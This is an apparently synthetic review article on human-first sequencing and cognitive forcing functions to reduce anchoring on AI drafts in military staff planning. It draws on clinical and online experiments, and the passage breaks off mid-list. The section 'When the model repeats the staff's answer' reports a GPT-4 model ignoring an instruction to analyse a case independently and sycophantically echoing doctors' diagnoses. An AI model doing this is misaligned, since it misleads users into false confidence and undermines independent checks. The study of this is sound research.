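# Human-first sequencing and cognitive forcing functions against anchoring on AI advice in military planning

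## Staff planning, AI drafts and the anchoring problem

In human-first sequencing, people record their own judgment before they see an AI's output. It is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which are steps in a decision that interrupt quick acceptance and make the person think the case through. Most of the research on them comes from medicine and from online experiments with volunteers. They are now relevant to military planners too, because a language model can draft a plan of attack in minutes, and officers who read that draft first may find it hard to think of a different one.

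### The staff and its process

A staff prepares decisions for the commander, who makes them and answers for them. Richards and Arrington (2026) explain in *The Machine Staff* that this arrangement exists because no commander can absorb the shifting intelligence, the state of friendly units, the terrain and the supply position all at once. Each staff section therefore follows one area and passes its judgments upward. To do this it keeps a running estimate, a constantly updated record of the facts and assumptions that matter to its area.

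The US Army's method for turning a mission into an order is the military decision-making process (MDMP). Its central product is the course of action (COA), one complete way of accomplishing the mission. The Department of the Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) sets out seven steps:

1. Receipt of mission. The staff gathers orders and maps, updates its estimates and draws up a planning timeline, and the commander gives initial guidance.
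2. Mission analysis. The staff studies the higher headquarters' order, the enemy, the terrain and its own forces, and defines the problem that the unit has to solve.
3. COA development. Planners generate options, array forces against them, and write up each one as a sketch and a statement.
4. COA analysis. The staff war-games each COA against what the enemy might do.
5. COA comparison. The staff weighs the COAs against common criteria, often in a decision matrix, a table that scores each COA on weighted criteria and adds up the results.
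6. COA approval. The commander chooses.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition. The staff writes the order and hands the plan to the people who will run it.

The governing manual is Field Manual 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), written for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, cites the current edition, from November 2024. The 2020 guide's rule of thumb is to spend half the planning time on the first three steps, and most of that half on receipt of mission and mission analysis. Planning time is already short because a headquarters is supposed to keep only a third of the available time for itself.

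In practice, staffs do not always follow the listed steps. Harrell, reporting what trainers see at division exercises, describes plans cells (nine posts on paper) that go from COA development straight to targeting without a war game. He recommends restoring the war game. Skipping it also matters for AI drafts, because the war game would normally expose a bad assumption.

Before a COA gets that far, it has to pass five tests. On the *Marine Corps Planning Web*, a planning chart, a feasible COA can succeed with the available time, space and resources, an acceptable one is worth its cost, a suitable one achieves the task and its purpose, a complete one covers every task, and distinguishable COAs differ from each other. Army planners use the same five words. A single AI draft can pass the first four tests on its own merits, but distinguishability applies only to a set of COAs. It is also the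 test most exposed to anchoring, since three COAs developed from one draft may differ only in their details.

### Where the model comes in

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) described an early prototype from the Army Research Laboratory. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 models excerpts of doctrine, then the mission, the terrain and a list of the forces on each side. Within seconds the system returned several courses of action (COAs), each with a name, a purpose and a picture of the proposed moves. The user picked one, refined it by typing comments, and could have a final version in a few minutes. Goecks and Waytowich tested the system on a river crossing in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II and found that it produced sound COAs faster than a human expert or reinforcement-learning programs.

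COA-GPT's workflow is more relevant to anchoring than its scores are. The workflow is AI-first, meaning that the human sees the machine's output from the start and then edits it. In the experiment, the human feedback consisted of the same two standard comments for every COA that received feedback, so the trial provides no evidence about how seeing a draft affects a commander's judgment.

Since then, the tools have moved from the laboratory to the workforce. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI, first offered Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the addition of the other two models on 31 August 2026. The ChatGPT version handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, according to *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026). By late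 September, a senior official put the number of users at more than two million in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many of them were planning operations, because people also use a portal like this for routine tasks such as shortening a memo.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is closer to operations. As Richards and Arrington describe it, the system continuously scans intelligence and operational data and produces options for commanders within seconds, while people still choose the targets. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, noted continuing concern about the power and governance of software agents. Thunderforge, a Defense Innovation Unit project, has brought planning agents to the US commands for the Pacific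 and Europe. The claim that such agents cut planning time by 36 percent comes from the vendor's own advertising, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, machine-generated COAs were also viable far more often than those of the human planners.

How officers use a model when they have one is less well documented. The best account is *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), which followed a small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College who had a language model in four of the five planning exercises of the 2024–2025 year. It concluded from surveys and the vendor's usage data that students used the model most in the early stages, above all in mission analysis, and less as planning went on. Students were also more willing to use it outside their own speciality. An artillery officer was much keener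 to ask the model when he was in a logistics or information post than when he was planning artillery.

These are self-reports and usage counts from one school, without published figures, and the students were learning the joint planning process, a close relative of the MDMP. If the pattern holds for working staffs, it creates two problems. Mission analysis feeds every later step, so an error there reaches all the COAs. And officers who consult the model mainly on unfamiliar subjects are using it where they are least able to catch its mistakes. Chapa and Cantu draw a different lesson, that teams underuse the tool later on. They recommend fixed checkpoints at which planners compare their own analysis with the model's, which is possible only if the team has done its own analysis by then.

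### Anchoring, automation bias and how to measure them

Anchoring is the tendency for a value or proposal seen early to influence later judgments. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, showing that even anchors irrelevant to the question shifted people's answers. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Some researchers treat anchoring on machine advice as part of automation bias, and the two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A planner who distrusts the model may still drift towards its draft because the draft gave her a first picture of the operation. Another planner may already have a sound plan and drop it because the machine disagrees, with no early anchor involved.

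Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Countermeasures that make people warier of all AI advice will tend to reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so an experiment that counts only overreliance can make a poor countermeasure look good.

For numerical judgments, researchers measure the pull with the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

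weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a logistics officer first estimates the fuel requirement at 40 truckloads, the model's estimate is 80, and the officer settles on 60. The weight of the advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it fully. A negative weight means the officer moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means the officer overshot it. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

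A weight of 0.5, or moving halfway toward the advice, is sensible when the advice is honest, independent and about as good as one's own estimate. People usually move less than that, about 30 percent of the way on average in ordinary advice-taking studies. The formula measures the size of a shift but not whether it improved the estimate. It also requires a first estimate, which nobody writes down in an AI-first workflow, so a headquarters that works that way could not calculate its own weight of advice.

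*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring on AI advice among working professionals. In the study, 28 pathology experts, most with more than fifteen years in the field, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI model's prediction on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images in each round.

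Rosbach and colleagues used a normalised weight, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. It is the distance the expert moved, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance left between the final estimate and the advice. It equals the plain ratio whenever the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, as in the fuel example. The mean weight was 0.51 overall. It was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, a modest but statistically significant difference. The advice had less influence when the model's prediction was poor, but it still had some.

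AI advice reduced the experts' typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. But in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert followed the AI's advice and moved their estimate across the 25 percent threshold, the minimum share of tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of those 67 cases, the expert's earlier estimate had been on the correct side. Rosbach and colleagues count these 38 cases, about 7 percent of all assisted estimates, as automation bias. The countdown did not make them more frequent, but it raised their average error from about 19 points to 28.

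The figure of 0.51 probably overstates the AI's influence somewhat. An expert who looks at the same image twice, two weeks apart, will seldom give the same number both times, and the normalised measure counts any such variation as movement caused by the advice. The experiment had no group that made a second estimate without the AI, which would have shown how large this variation is. A separate regression estimated how much each source contributed to the final answer, with a coefficient of 0.55 for the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's prediction. It is therefore fair to say that the AI's prediction had a little under half the weight in the final answer.

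These participants were professionals working in their own field, so they resemble a planning staff more than online volunteers do. But each worked alone, on a single number, with little at stake. Participants with more professional experience relied less on the AI, and that pattern seems likely to carry over to planning staffs, since the Marine students used their model mostly in fields where they had little experience.

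### Why a whole plan anchors differently

No single scale measures how far a staff has moved from a model's draft plan. Suppose the draft for a river crossing puts the main effort, the part of the force that gets priority for support, at the northern bridge, on the assumption that the enemy reserve will stay in the south. The staff may change the artillery schedule, swap two battalions, add a deception and delay the start by six hours. The plan now looks quite different, but it keeps the model's objective, main effort and assumption about the reserve. Each of these makes the other two seem natural, so an officer who wants to question the assumption has to reconsider the whole design.

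Unlike a numerical estimate, a plan becomes harder to revise by the hour. Once the logisticians have built a fuel plan around the northern bridge and the engineers have sited their equipment there, moving the main effort means discarding their work. Part of what looks like anchoring in a staff may therefore be a reasonable reluctance to start again with little time left. The pathology experiment cannot separate the two because its participants had no work to discard.

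The closest thing to direct military evidence is a wargame held at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, which Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe in *AI Command and Staff*. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged its use at first, but once they permitted it, the team immediately asked it for a solution. The resulting plan looked sound but failed the feasibility test because it ignored resource limits, and the players took about thirty minutes of play to notice. Even then, one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

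Another of their exercises, held on 1 July with Army strategists in training, had a less clear result. The students had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack, and their final policy was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. But neither they nor the model mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought an obvious omission. The students may well have missed it without any help, since the scenario did not mention it either. Still, the episode illustrates that a group can reject a draft's conclusion and leave out what the draft left out. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and neither game had a comparison that could isolate the effect of the draft.

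Planners can also anchor on their own work. Harrell recommends a face-to-face handover between planning cells partly because a fresh team asks questions and finds refinements that the original planners miss after days on the same problem. A staff that drafts first will likewise be anchored by its own draft. The case for drafting first depends on the staff making different errors from the model, so that comparing the two drafts can expose some of each.

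Military writers have begun to propose their own remedies. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) recommends countering automation bias during training, through simulation-supported planning exercises with mandatory reflection phases. The measures below are used during planning itself and differ mainly in timing.

| Countermeasure | What the staff does | Point in the MDMP |
|---|---|---|
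| Staff-first drafting | Records its own analysis or COA before opening the model's | Mission analysis and COA development |
| Delayed or withheld output | Sees the model's answer after a pause, in part, or only on request | Each query to the model, mostly in mission analysis and COA development |
| Second opinion or critic | Submits a finished COA for the model to challenge | End of COA development, and COA analysis |
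| Unranked options | Receives several COAs from the model with no favourite marked | COA development, before comparison begins |
| Structured comparison | Judges every COA on the same criteria, for example in a decision matrix | COA comparison |
| Parallel cell | Has a second group plan without seeing the first group's work or the model's | Mission analysis through COA development, with the results meeting at COA comparison |

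## Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Staff-first drafting, the first countermeasure in the table above, follows a sequence that psychologists have long used with individuals. In this sequence, called the judge-advisor system, a "judge" gives an answer, receives advice and answers again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used it to study advice from several AIs. In a typical trial, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about them and rated their own confidence. They then read an AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, to check that they were reading carefully. Then they made the prediction and rated their confidence again.

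### The sequence, step by step

In a headquarters the sequence would have four steps:

1. Private judgment. The planners study the order, the map and the running estimates with the model closed.
2. Recorded commitment. They write down their answer, the assumptions under it and how sure they are, in a file that nobody edits afterwards.
3. Disclosure. They open the model's answer to the same question.
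4. Revision. They go through the differences and decide each one, either keeping their own version or changing it.

The written record is the easiest part to do badly. In the river crossing example, the model's draft puts the main effort at the northern bridge and assumes that the enemy reserve will stay in the south. Suppose the staff also chose the northern bridge, but expected the reserve to arrive there within three hours and planned to hold the far bank by then. If the staff recorded only "main effort north", the two plans will look the same, and the staff will probably take the model's draft as confirmation. If it also recorded the three-hour estimate, it will see that the plans differ on where the reserve will go, which is perhaps the most important difference to settle.

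Deciding first should give people an anchor of their own, so that the AI's answer has to move them away from a view they already hold. It should also make disagreement visible. A logistics officer who reads the model's figure of 80 truckloads before making an estimate may feel that she would have said much the same. If she has already written down 40, she can see that her estimate was half the model's.

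Anchoring on one's own answer, by itself, only replaces overreliance on the AI with underreliance. Visible disagreement with the AI can improve the decision if people investigate the differences and resolve them correctly. The experiments provide fairly good evidence for the first effect and mixed evidence for the second.

### Advice has less influence when it comes second

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested the effect of reading order on 278 online participants who judged four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Everyone first read the product description. Some then read an AI summary of the customer reviews, followed by customer reviews, and the others read the two in the opposite order. They rated the product after each stage. The AI summary influenced people more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence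 in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes affected their product ratings more. This is a good argument for the written record, because people evidently cannot tell by introspection how much AI text has influenced them.

*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* found a similar effect with clips from the television show Golden Balls, in which contestants talk to each other before choosing whether to cooperate. Participants watched the conversation and predicted the choice. They relied significantly more on an algorithm's flag when they saw it before the video than after it. The algorithms were much better at the task than the participants, so relying less on the flag probably did not help those who saw it late.

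Unlike shoppers and television viewers, the participants in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) had professional judgment to defend. They were 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool estimated the likelihood of each finding and flagged those at 60 percent or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight made provisional diagnoses before clicking a button to reveal the output, and could then revise their diagnoses.

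When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group marked it as present 71 percent of the time and the human-first group 65 percent. The gap is small and, with so few participants, statistically weak (p = 0.07, against the researchers' lenient threshold of 0.1). In a sharper test, the researchers compared findings just below and just above the 60 percent line, where the AI's estimates are nearly the same and only the flag differs. Across that line, the share marked as present rose from 20 to 48 percent among AI-first radiologists and from 25 to 40 percent among human-first radiologists, so the flag had roughly twice as much influence on those who saw it from the start.

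The order made almost no difference for critical findings, which need immediate care. The AI-first group accepted 67 percent of flags for these findings and the human-first group 65 percent, compared with 76 and 65 percent for the rest. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the critical findings. A military staff might likewise examine its main effort more carefully than its supply tables. However, the researchers added the analysis of critical findings after seeing their results, so it needs to be repeated.

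### Which order produces better decisions

Agreeing less with an AI is useful only when the AI is wrong. In the X-ray experiment, about half of the AI's flags were mistaken when measured against the majority view of a panel of radiologists. The AI was still right on 94 percent of all findings, because most findings are absent in any given dog and it usually left those unflagged.

Fogliato and colleagues also analyzed separately the findings on which experts seldom disagree, where the panel's answer is most trustworthy. The AI-first group was more accurate when the AI was right about these findings (96 percent versus 94), while the human-first group was more accurate when the AI was wrong (66 percent versus 62). Across all findings, accuracy was almost the same, at 91 percent for AI-first and 90 percent for human-first, and both groups scored below the AI alone.

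Earlier experiments with lay people leaned slightly towards human-first. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 online workers to estimate the risk that a criminal defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date, and 732 others to estimate the risk that a borrower would default. In one of six conditions, which they called "update", participants made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and predicted again. In others the algorithm's prediction was there from the start, and in one of these it was already filled in on the answer form. Each prediction earned a score:

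score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. A prediction of 50 percent therefore always scores 0.75, and a prediction of 100 percent scores either 1 or 0.

The update condition, in which participants predicted first, scored best in both settings, but Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal. No condition led participants to rely more on the algorithm where it performed well and less where it performed badly. They also mention two other experiments with lay participants. One, by Fogliato and two other colleagues, found no difference between the orders. The other, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, also had an "update" condition and found less reliance on wrong advice.

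The best evidence for human-first sequencing comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, a study in *Management Science* in which physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud. Some received the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis, some received it together with the clinical information, and a control group received none. Physicians who diagnosed first were the most accurate and the best calibrated, meaning that their confidence most closely matched how often they were right. The control group did worst. From the physicians' comments as they worked, the researchers concluded that those who diagnosed first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

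This is how visible disagreement is meant to work. But people who have to talk through their reasoning may examine an AI's reasoning more closely than they would in a busy clinic or in a command post at night.

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, found the opposite in two experiments with doctors in Italy. In the first, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs) with a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis at the start scored 82 to 83 percent, while doctors who diagnosed first scored 63 to 69 percent after seeing the advice, depending on their experience and whether they had also read an explanation.

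The AI-first readers did better than the AI, which was right 70 percent of the time, and better than unaided doctors, who scored 45 percent if they were novices and 66 percent if they were experts. To reach 83 percent, the AI-first novices must have accepted nearly all the good advice and also correctly answered at least 13 of every 30 cases where the advice was wrong, which is about the rate for unaided novices. That would be an unusually good combination, and the result comes from two groups of just over twenty people each. The researchers also made sure that the advice was correct in the first five cases, which a military staff can't count on.

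In the other experiment, 12 radiologists read 240 knee scans with an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. They were again more accurate on average when they saw the AI's answer first, but the difference came from cases where the AI highlighted the regions of the scan behind its diagnosis. In those cases, accuracy was 83 to 86 percent for AI-first and 73 to 80 percent for human-first. Without the highlighting, accuracy was about the same in either order.

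### The trial with a language model

The task in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) was the closest to a planner's work, because doctors used a language model and wrote answers to open questions. The researchers randomly assigned 70 US doctors, 27 to the AI-first order and 43 to the human-first order. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions to analyse the case itself, then compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise both. After reading its output, human-first doctors had to either revise or keep their answers.

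Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave the AI-first doctors an average of 85 percent and the human-first doctors 82. The human-first doctors' original answers, written without AI, scored 75, lower than either group's answers with AI. The 3-point gap between the two groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect a gap of 10 points and could have missed a smaller real difference.

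On the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions, AI-first scored 8.9 points higher than human-first. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 16 points, so the true advantage could be trivial or large. They present the whole trial as exploratory, meant to generate hypotheses. The result still matters here because these decisions are the trial's closest equivalent to a course of action in military planning.

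Doctors who decided before seeing the model's output still learned from it. After they saw it, their actionable scores rose in 36 percent of cases and fell in 8 percent.

Human-first doctors took only modestly longer, averaging 688 seconds per case against 631 for AI-first doctors, a difference that could be chance. But six doctors, all in the human-first group, did not follow the procedure in every case. Some pasted in the case without their own answers. When Everett and colleagues excluded these six, the human-first average rose to 723 seconds, about 15 percent more than AI-first, and the difference became statistically significant. Excluding people from only one group can distort a comparison, though, since doctors who skip steps may work fast anyway. Even with a facilitator on hand, one in seven strayed from the human-first procedure within a single hour.

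The radiologists in the X-ray experiment took about 190 seconds per image in either order. These times are a poor guide to how much time human-first work would add for a military staff. The doctors had to write out a full answer in both groups, so answering first added only a round of revision. A staff that starts from the AI's answer can skip most of the drafting, and it would lose that time saving if it drafted first.

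### Teams

All of these participants worked alone. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions together. Teams decided better when the algorithm's advice came early, because they adopted it more readily. But they also put less joint effort into working out how the problem fitted together and what was driving the outcome. When the algorithm was poor, the combination of heavier reliance and less discussion lowered their performance.

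Losing that discussion harms a staff even when the early advice is good. Officers who have argued a plan through know why each unit is where it is, and they need that knowledge when the enemy does something unexpected and there is no time to plan again.

In *It Depends on the Timing*, online teams worked on a product development task in which each member held part of the relevant information. A chatbot supplied critical facts in either the first or second half of the discussion. Teams that got the facts early made better decisions. Since this chatbot supplied missing information for the team to discuss, the result suggests that planners could ask the model early for facts, such as bridge classifications or march times, but wait to read its proposed COA until they have their own.

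### Clinging to the first answer

Human-first sequencing can fail because people also anchor on their own answers. The eight human-first radiologists in the X-ray experiment made 10,560 diagnoses between them and changed 70 after seeing the AI's output, about 5 percent of the cases in which they and the AI disagreed. They often spent very little time on the output, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

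Fogliato and colleagues also asked the radiologists to mark any finding on which they would want a colleague's opinion. When they saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, human-first radiologists wanted a second opinion less often than AI-first radiologists did (9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent). The human-first group also rated the AI as useful on fewer images (17 percent, compared with 36 percent), though with so few participants that difference could be due to chance.

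Fogliato and colleagues attribute this to the effort of switching tasks: a radiologist who has finished with an image finds it easier to dismiss the advice than to reopen the image. Cabitza and colleagues suspect belief perseverance, the tendency to hold on to a belief despite contrary evidence. They add that an AI that agrees with a first diagnosis can make the clinician complacent. If effort is the obstacle, the staff should set aside time for revision, but overcoming belief perseverance may require someone other than the original author to judge the differences.

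*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each step up a five-point scale of confidence in the first answer went with 42 percent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58). The analysis adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right, so the pattern isn't just a matter of people being confident when they are correct. The exact figure means little, because the study had only 27 participants and the analysis wasn't planned in advance. But the pattern is still a concern for headquarters, where the most confident planner may also be the most senior.

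The pathologists that Rosbach and colleagues studied were much more flexible, moving about halfway to the AI's figure. They were estimating a percentage, so they could compromise, and two weeks had passed since their first estimate. The radiologists had answered yes or no a minute or two earlier and could only keep or reverse that answer. A staff choosing between two bridges is closer to the radiologists' position, and it has also put hours of work into its choice.

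### When the model repeats the staff's answer

A language model can also anchor on the human. In the human-first arm of the GPT-4 trial, doctors pasted their own answers into the system together with the case. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, quotes an instruction meant to keep the model independent by having it conduct its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input information". In the transcripts, the model often appeared not to comply.

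To check whether the model's list of five diagnoses was really independent, Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each arm, matched by patient, and compared the model's lists with the three diagnoses that human-first doctors had written down. In the human-first arm, where the model had received the doctor's list, all three diagnoses reappeared in the model's list in 14 of the 29 cases (48 percent). In the AI-first arm, where it had not, all three appeared in one case (3 percent). For recommended next steps, complete overlap was 52 percent in the human-first arm and 24 percent in the AI-first arm.

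This copying undermines the purpose of the comparison. A doctor who sees an apparently independent source repeat all three of her diagnoses has reason to feel surer of them, though she has learned almost nothing. The copies also fill three of the five places on the list, leaving only two for anything she had missed. Everett and colleagues connect the problem to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which can arise because training rewards answers that people like.

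The copying also complicates the trial's main result. Human-first doctors got less independent advice than AI-first doctors, so some of the 8.9-point gap may come from the copying rather than from the order in which people saw things. In a tenth of human-first cases, the model also failed to display the comparison of the two analyses. A fair test of human-first would withhold the doctor's answer from the model until the model had produced its own. Military staff can do the same by running the model without showing it their plan.

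The older experiments did not have this problem. The X-ray tool processed only images, and Cabitza and colleagues prepared their AI's advice beforehand, so the person being advised could not influence either AI. Their results describe human-first sequencing with an adviser that is independent by design. The GPT-4 trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025, and newer models may copy more or less than GPT-4 did.

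### Recording what nobody knows

Sometimes the honest first answer is "I don't know", and there is evidence that people stop giving that answer when an AI is at hand. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro report five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, so that following it could not be a sensible way to save effort.

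In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36 and 44 percent of the time, while those with AI available declined 6 and 3 percent of the time. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people with AI were right 9.2 percent of the time and people without it 27.5 percent. In the one experiment that measured it, confidence averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without. The results were much the same when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. Paying ten cents for each correct answer and deducting ten for each wrong one made people somewhat more careful, but those with AI still declined no more than 8 percent of the time.

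The experiments used film trivia, which differs greatly from mission analysis, and nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right. No participants answered before seeing the advice, so the experiments can't show that human-first sequencing would preserve "I don't know" answers, but they do show that such answers could be lost without it. A planner who is unsure whether the riverbed will bear tanks would normally write that down and ask the engineers to find out. If she first reads an AI draft that sends tanks across the ford, she may never think to ask. When the staff has listed its unknowns beforehand, it can look for each one in the draft and ask where the model got its answer.

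### Why the studies disagree

| Experiment | Participants | How good the AI was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | Online workers estimating risks | Better than the average participant | Human-first slightly ahead |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists | Better than the radiologists, though half its flags were wrong | About level |
| Cabitza and colleagues, ECGs | 44 cardiology residents and specialists | 70 percent right, against 45 to 66 for unaided readers | AI-first well ahead |
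| Cabitza and colleagues, knee scans | 12 radiologists | 80 percent right, about the same as unaided readers | AI-first ahead with explanations, level without |
| *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* | Physicians thinking aloud | Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Human-first ahead |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 doctors using GPT-4 | 87 percent, against 75 for unaided doctors | Level overall, AI-first ahead on actionable decisions |

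Much of the disagreement comes down to how often the AI is right when it and the human differ. Suppose a staff and a model disagree on 100 points, and one of them is right on each. Every time the staff switches to a correct answer it gains a point, and every time it abandons one it loses a point. The net gain is then:

(points where the model is right × share of those on which the staff switches) − (points where the model is wrong × share of those on which the staff switches)

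With invented but plausible rates, three kinds of staff would fare like this:

| How the staff responds | Model right on 70 points | Model right on 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Clings: switches on 5 percent, whoever is right | +2 | −2 |
| Defers: switches on 90 percent, whoever is right | +36 | −36 |
| Examines: switches on 60 percent when the model is right, 20 percent when it is wrong | +36 | +4 |

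When the model is good, a staff that defers to it does just as well as a staff that examines its advice. An experiment with an accurate AI can therefore make AI-first look excellent even if nobody examined the advice. Only cases with bad advice reveal the difference, so the physicians' ability to tell correct advice from incorrect in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* matters more than their average score. The table also shows that a staff that clings to its own answer does poorly when the model is good, and the radiologists in the X-ray experiment came close to that pattern.

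Whether people had to revisit their answers probably matters as well. The radiologists could glance at the AI's output and move on to the next image, and they usually did. The doctors in the GPT-4 trial had to revise or keep their written answers with a critique on the screen, and they changed their answers far more often. Fourteen of them had no exchange with the model beyond the required input, but all fourteen changed something after reading its analysis. The comparison is imperfect because the doctors also received reasons, while the radiologists got only a flag and a percentage. Still, it suggests that the revision step should require a written decision on each difference, with a reason.

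The task also matters. The X-ray form already listed all 33 findings, and the AI could not add any. The doctors using GPT-4 had to come up with the diagnoses themselves, and in that kind of task an early list from a model can supply one they would never have thought of. COA development also requires people to come up with the options, which is a reason to look at the model's ideas early, although a planner who starts from the model's list may also stop there.

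None of these experiments varied the order and people's expectations of the AI together over a long run of decisions. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes an experiment designed to do so, using a forecasting task inspired by aviation. Some participants also receive warnings about the system's accuracy. The paper has not yet reported results.

A staff on operations seldom knows which column of the second table applies, because it fights each battle once and never sees how the other plan would have turned out. Despite their own results, Cabitza and colleagues recommend human-first working at the start of any AI project and at regular intervals afterwards, because the first judgments let an organisation measure what the AI adds and notice if its people are losing their skills. A headquarters could record its first judgments during exercises, where an opposing force tests the plan, and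 learn on which kinds of question its own first answers tend to be better than the model's.

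## Delays, requests and partial answers

A staff that drafts first may spend hours on work that the model could have done in minutes. Lighter measures keep the model available but restrict its answers. The software can make the planner wait, answer only on request, show its answer only when the planner disagrees with it, or give part of an answer. Another measure is to provide the whole draft but require the planner to question it before using it. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly in short sessions with online volunteers.

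### From the clinic to the screen

Cognitive forcing functions originated in medicine, where many wrong diagnoses come from doctors who had the necessary knowledge but settled on an explanation too early. In a diagnostic time-out, the doctor stops before committing to a diagnosis and asks what else could explain the symptoms. A checklist reminds her of causes that are easy to forget. A rule may require her to exclude a specific alternative, such as a blood clot in the lung, before she sends a patient with chest pain home. These steps happen as the doctor decides, whereas a lecture on bias helps only if she remembers it then.

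Cognitive forcing functions are based on the dual-process account of thinking, in which System 1 is fast and automatic and System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. System 1 works well most of the time, and much of an expert's skill lies in recognising patterns quickly, but it also leads to predictable mistakes. A forcing function is meant to interrupt System 1 long enough for System 2 to take over. Some researchers now want to add AI to this account as a third system of thought, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

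Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the dual-process account to AI advice. They argued that people form a general impression of how good the AI is and accept or reject its recommendations on that basis, seldom weighing each one on its merits. Adding an explanation can make this worse, because people take its mere presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

The techniques have a mixed record in medicine itself. Sherbino and colleagues (2014) taught cognitive forcing strategies to senior medical students working in emergency departments, and the students made about as many errors on test cases as students without the training. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes a randomised trial with medical professionals from Britain, Ireland and North America, using written cases designed to mislead. The tool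 did not reduce errors either. Both interventions encouraged people to examine their own thinking without giving them new information about the patient, and a doctor who reconsiders a case without the fact that would change her mind will probably reach the same diagnosis.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each photograph of a meal, participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates to remove, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. The researchers analysed the results of 199 participants and excluded most of the others for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate.

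A simulated AI advised them and was right about the ingredient to remove 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing something else. The experiment compared six arrangements:

- no AI at all;
- the AI's suggestion and explanation, shown immediately;
- the same, with a confidence percentage whenever the AI was uncertain;
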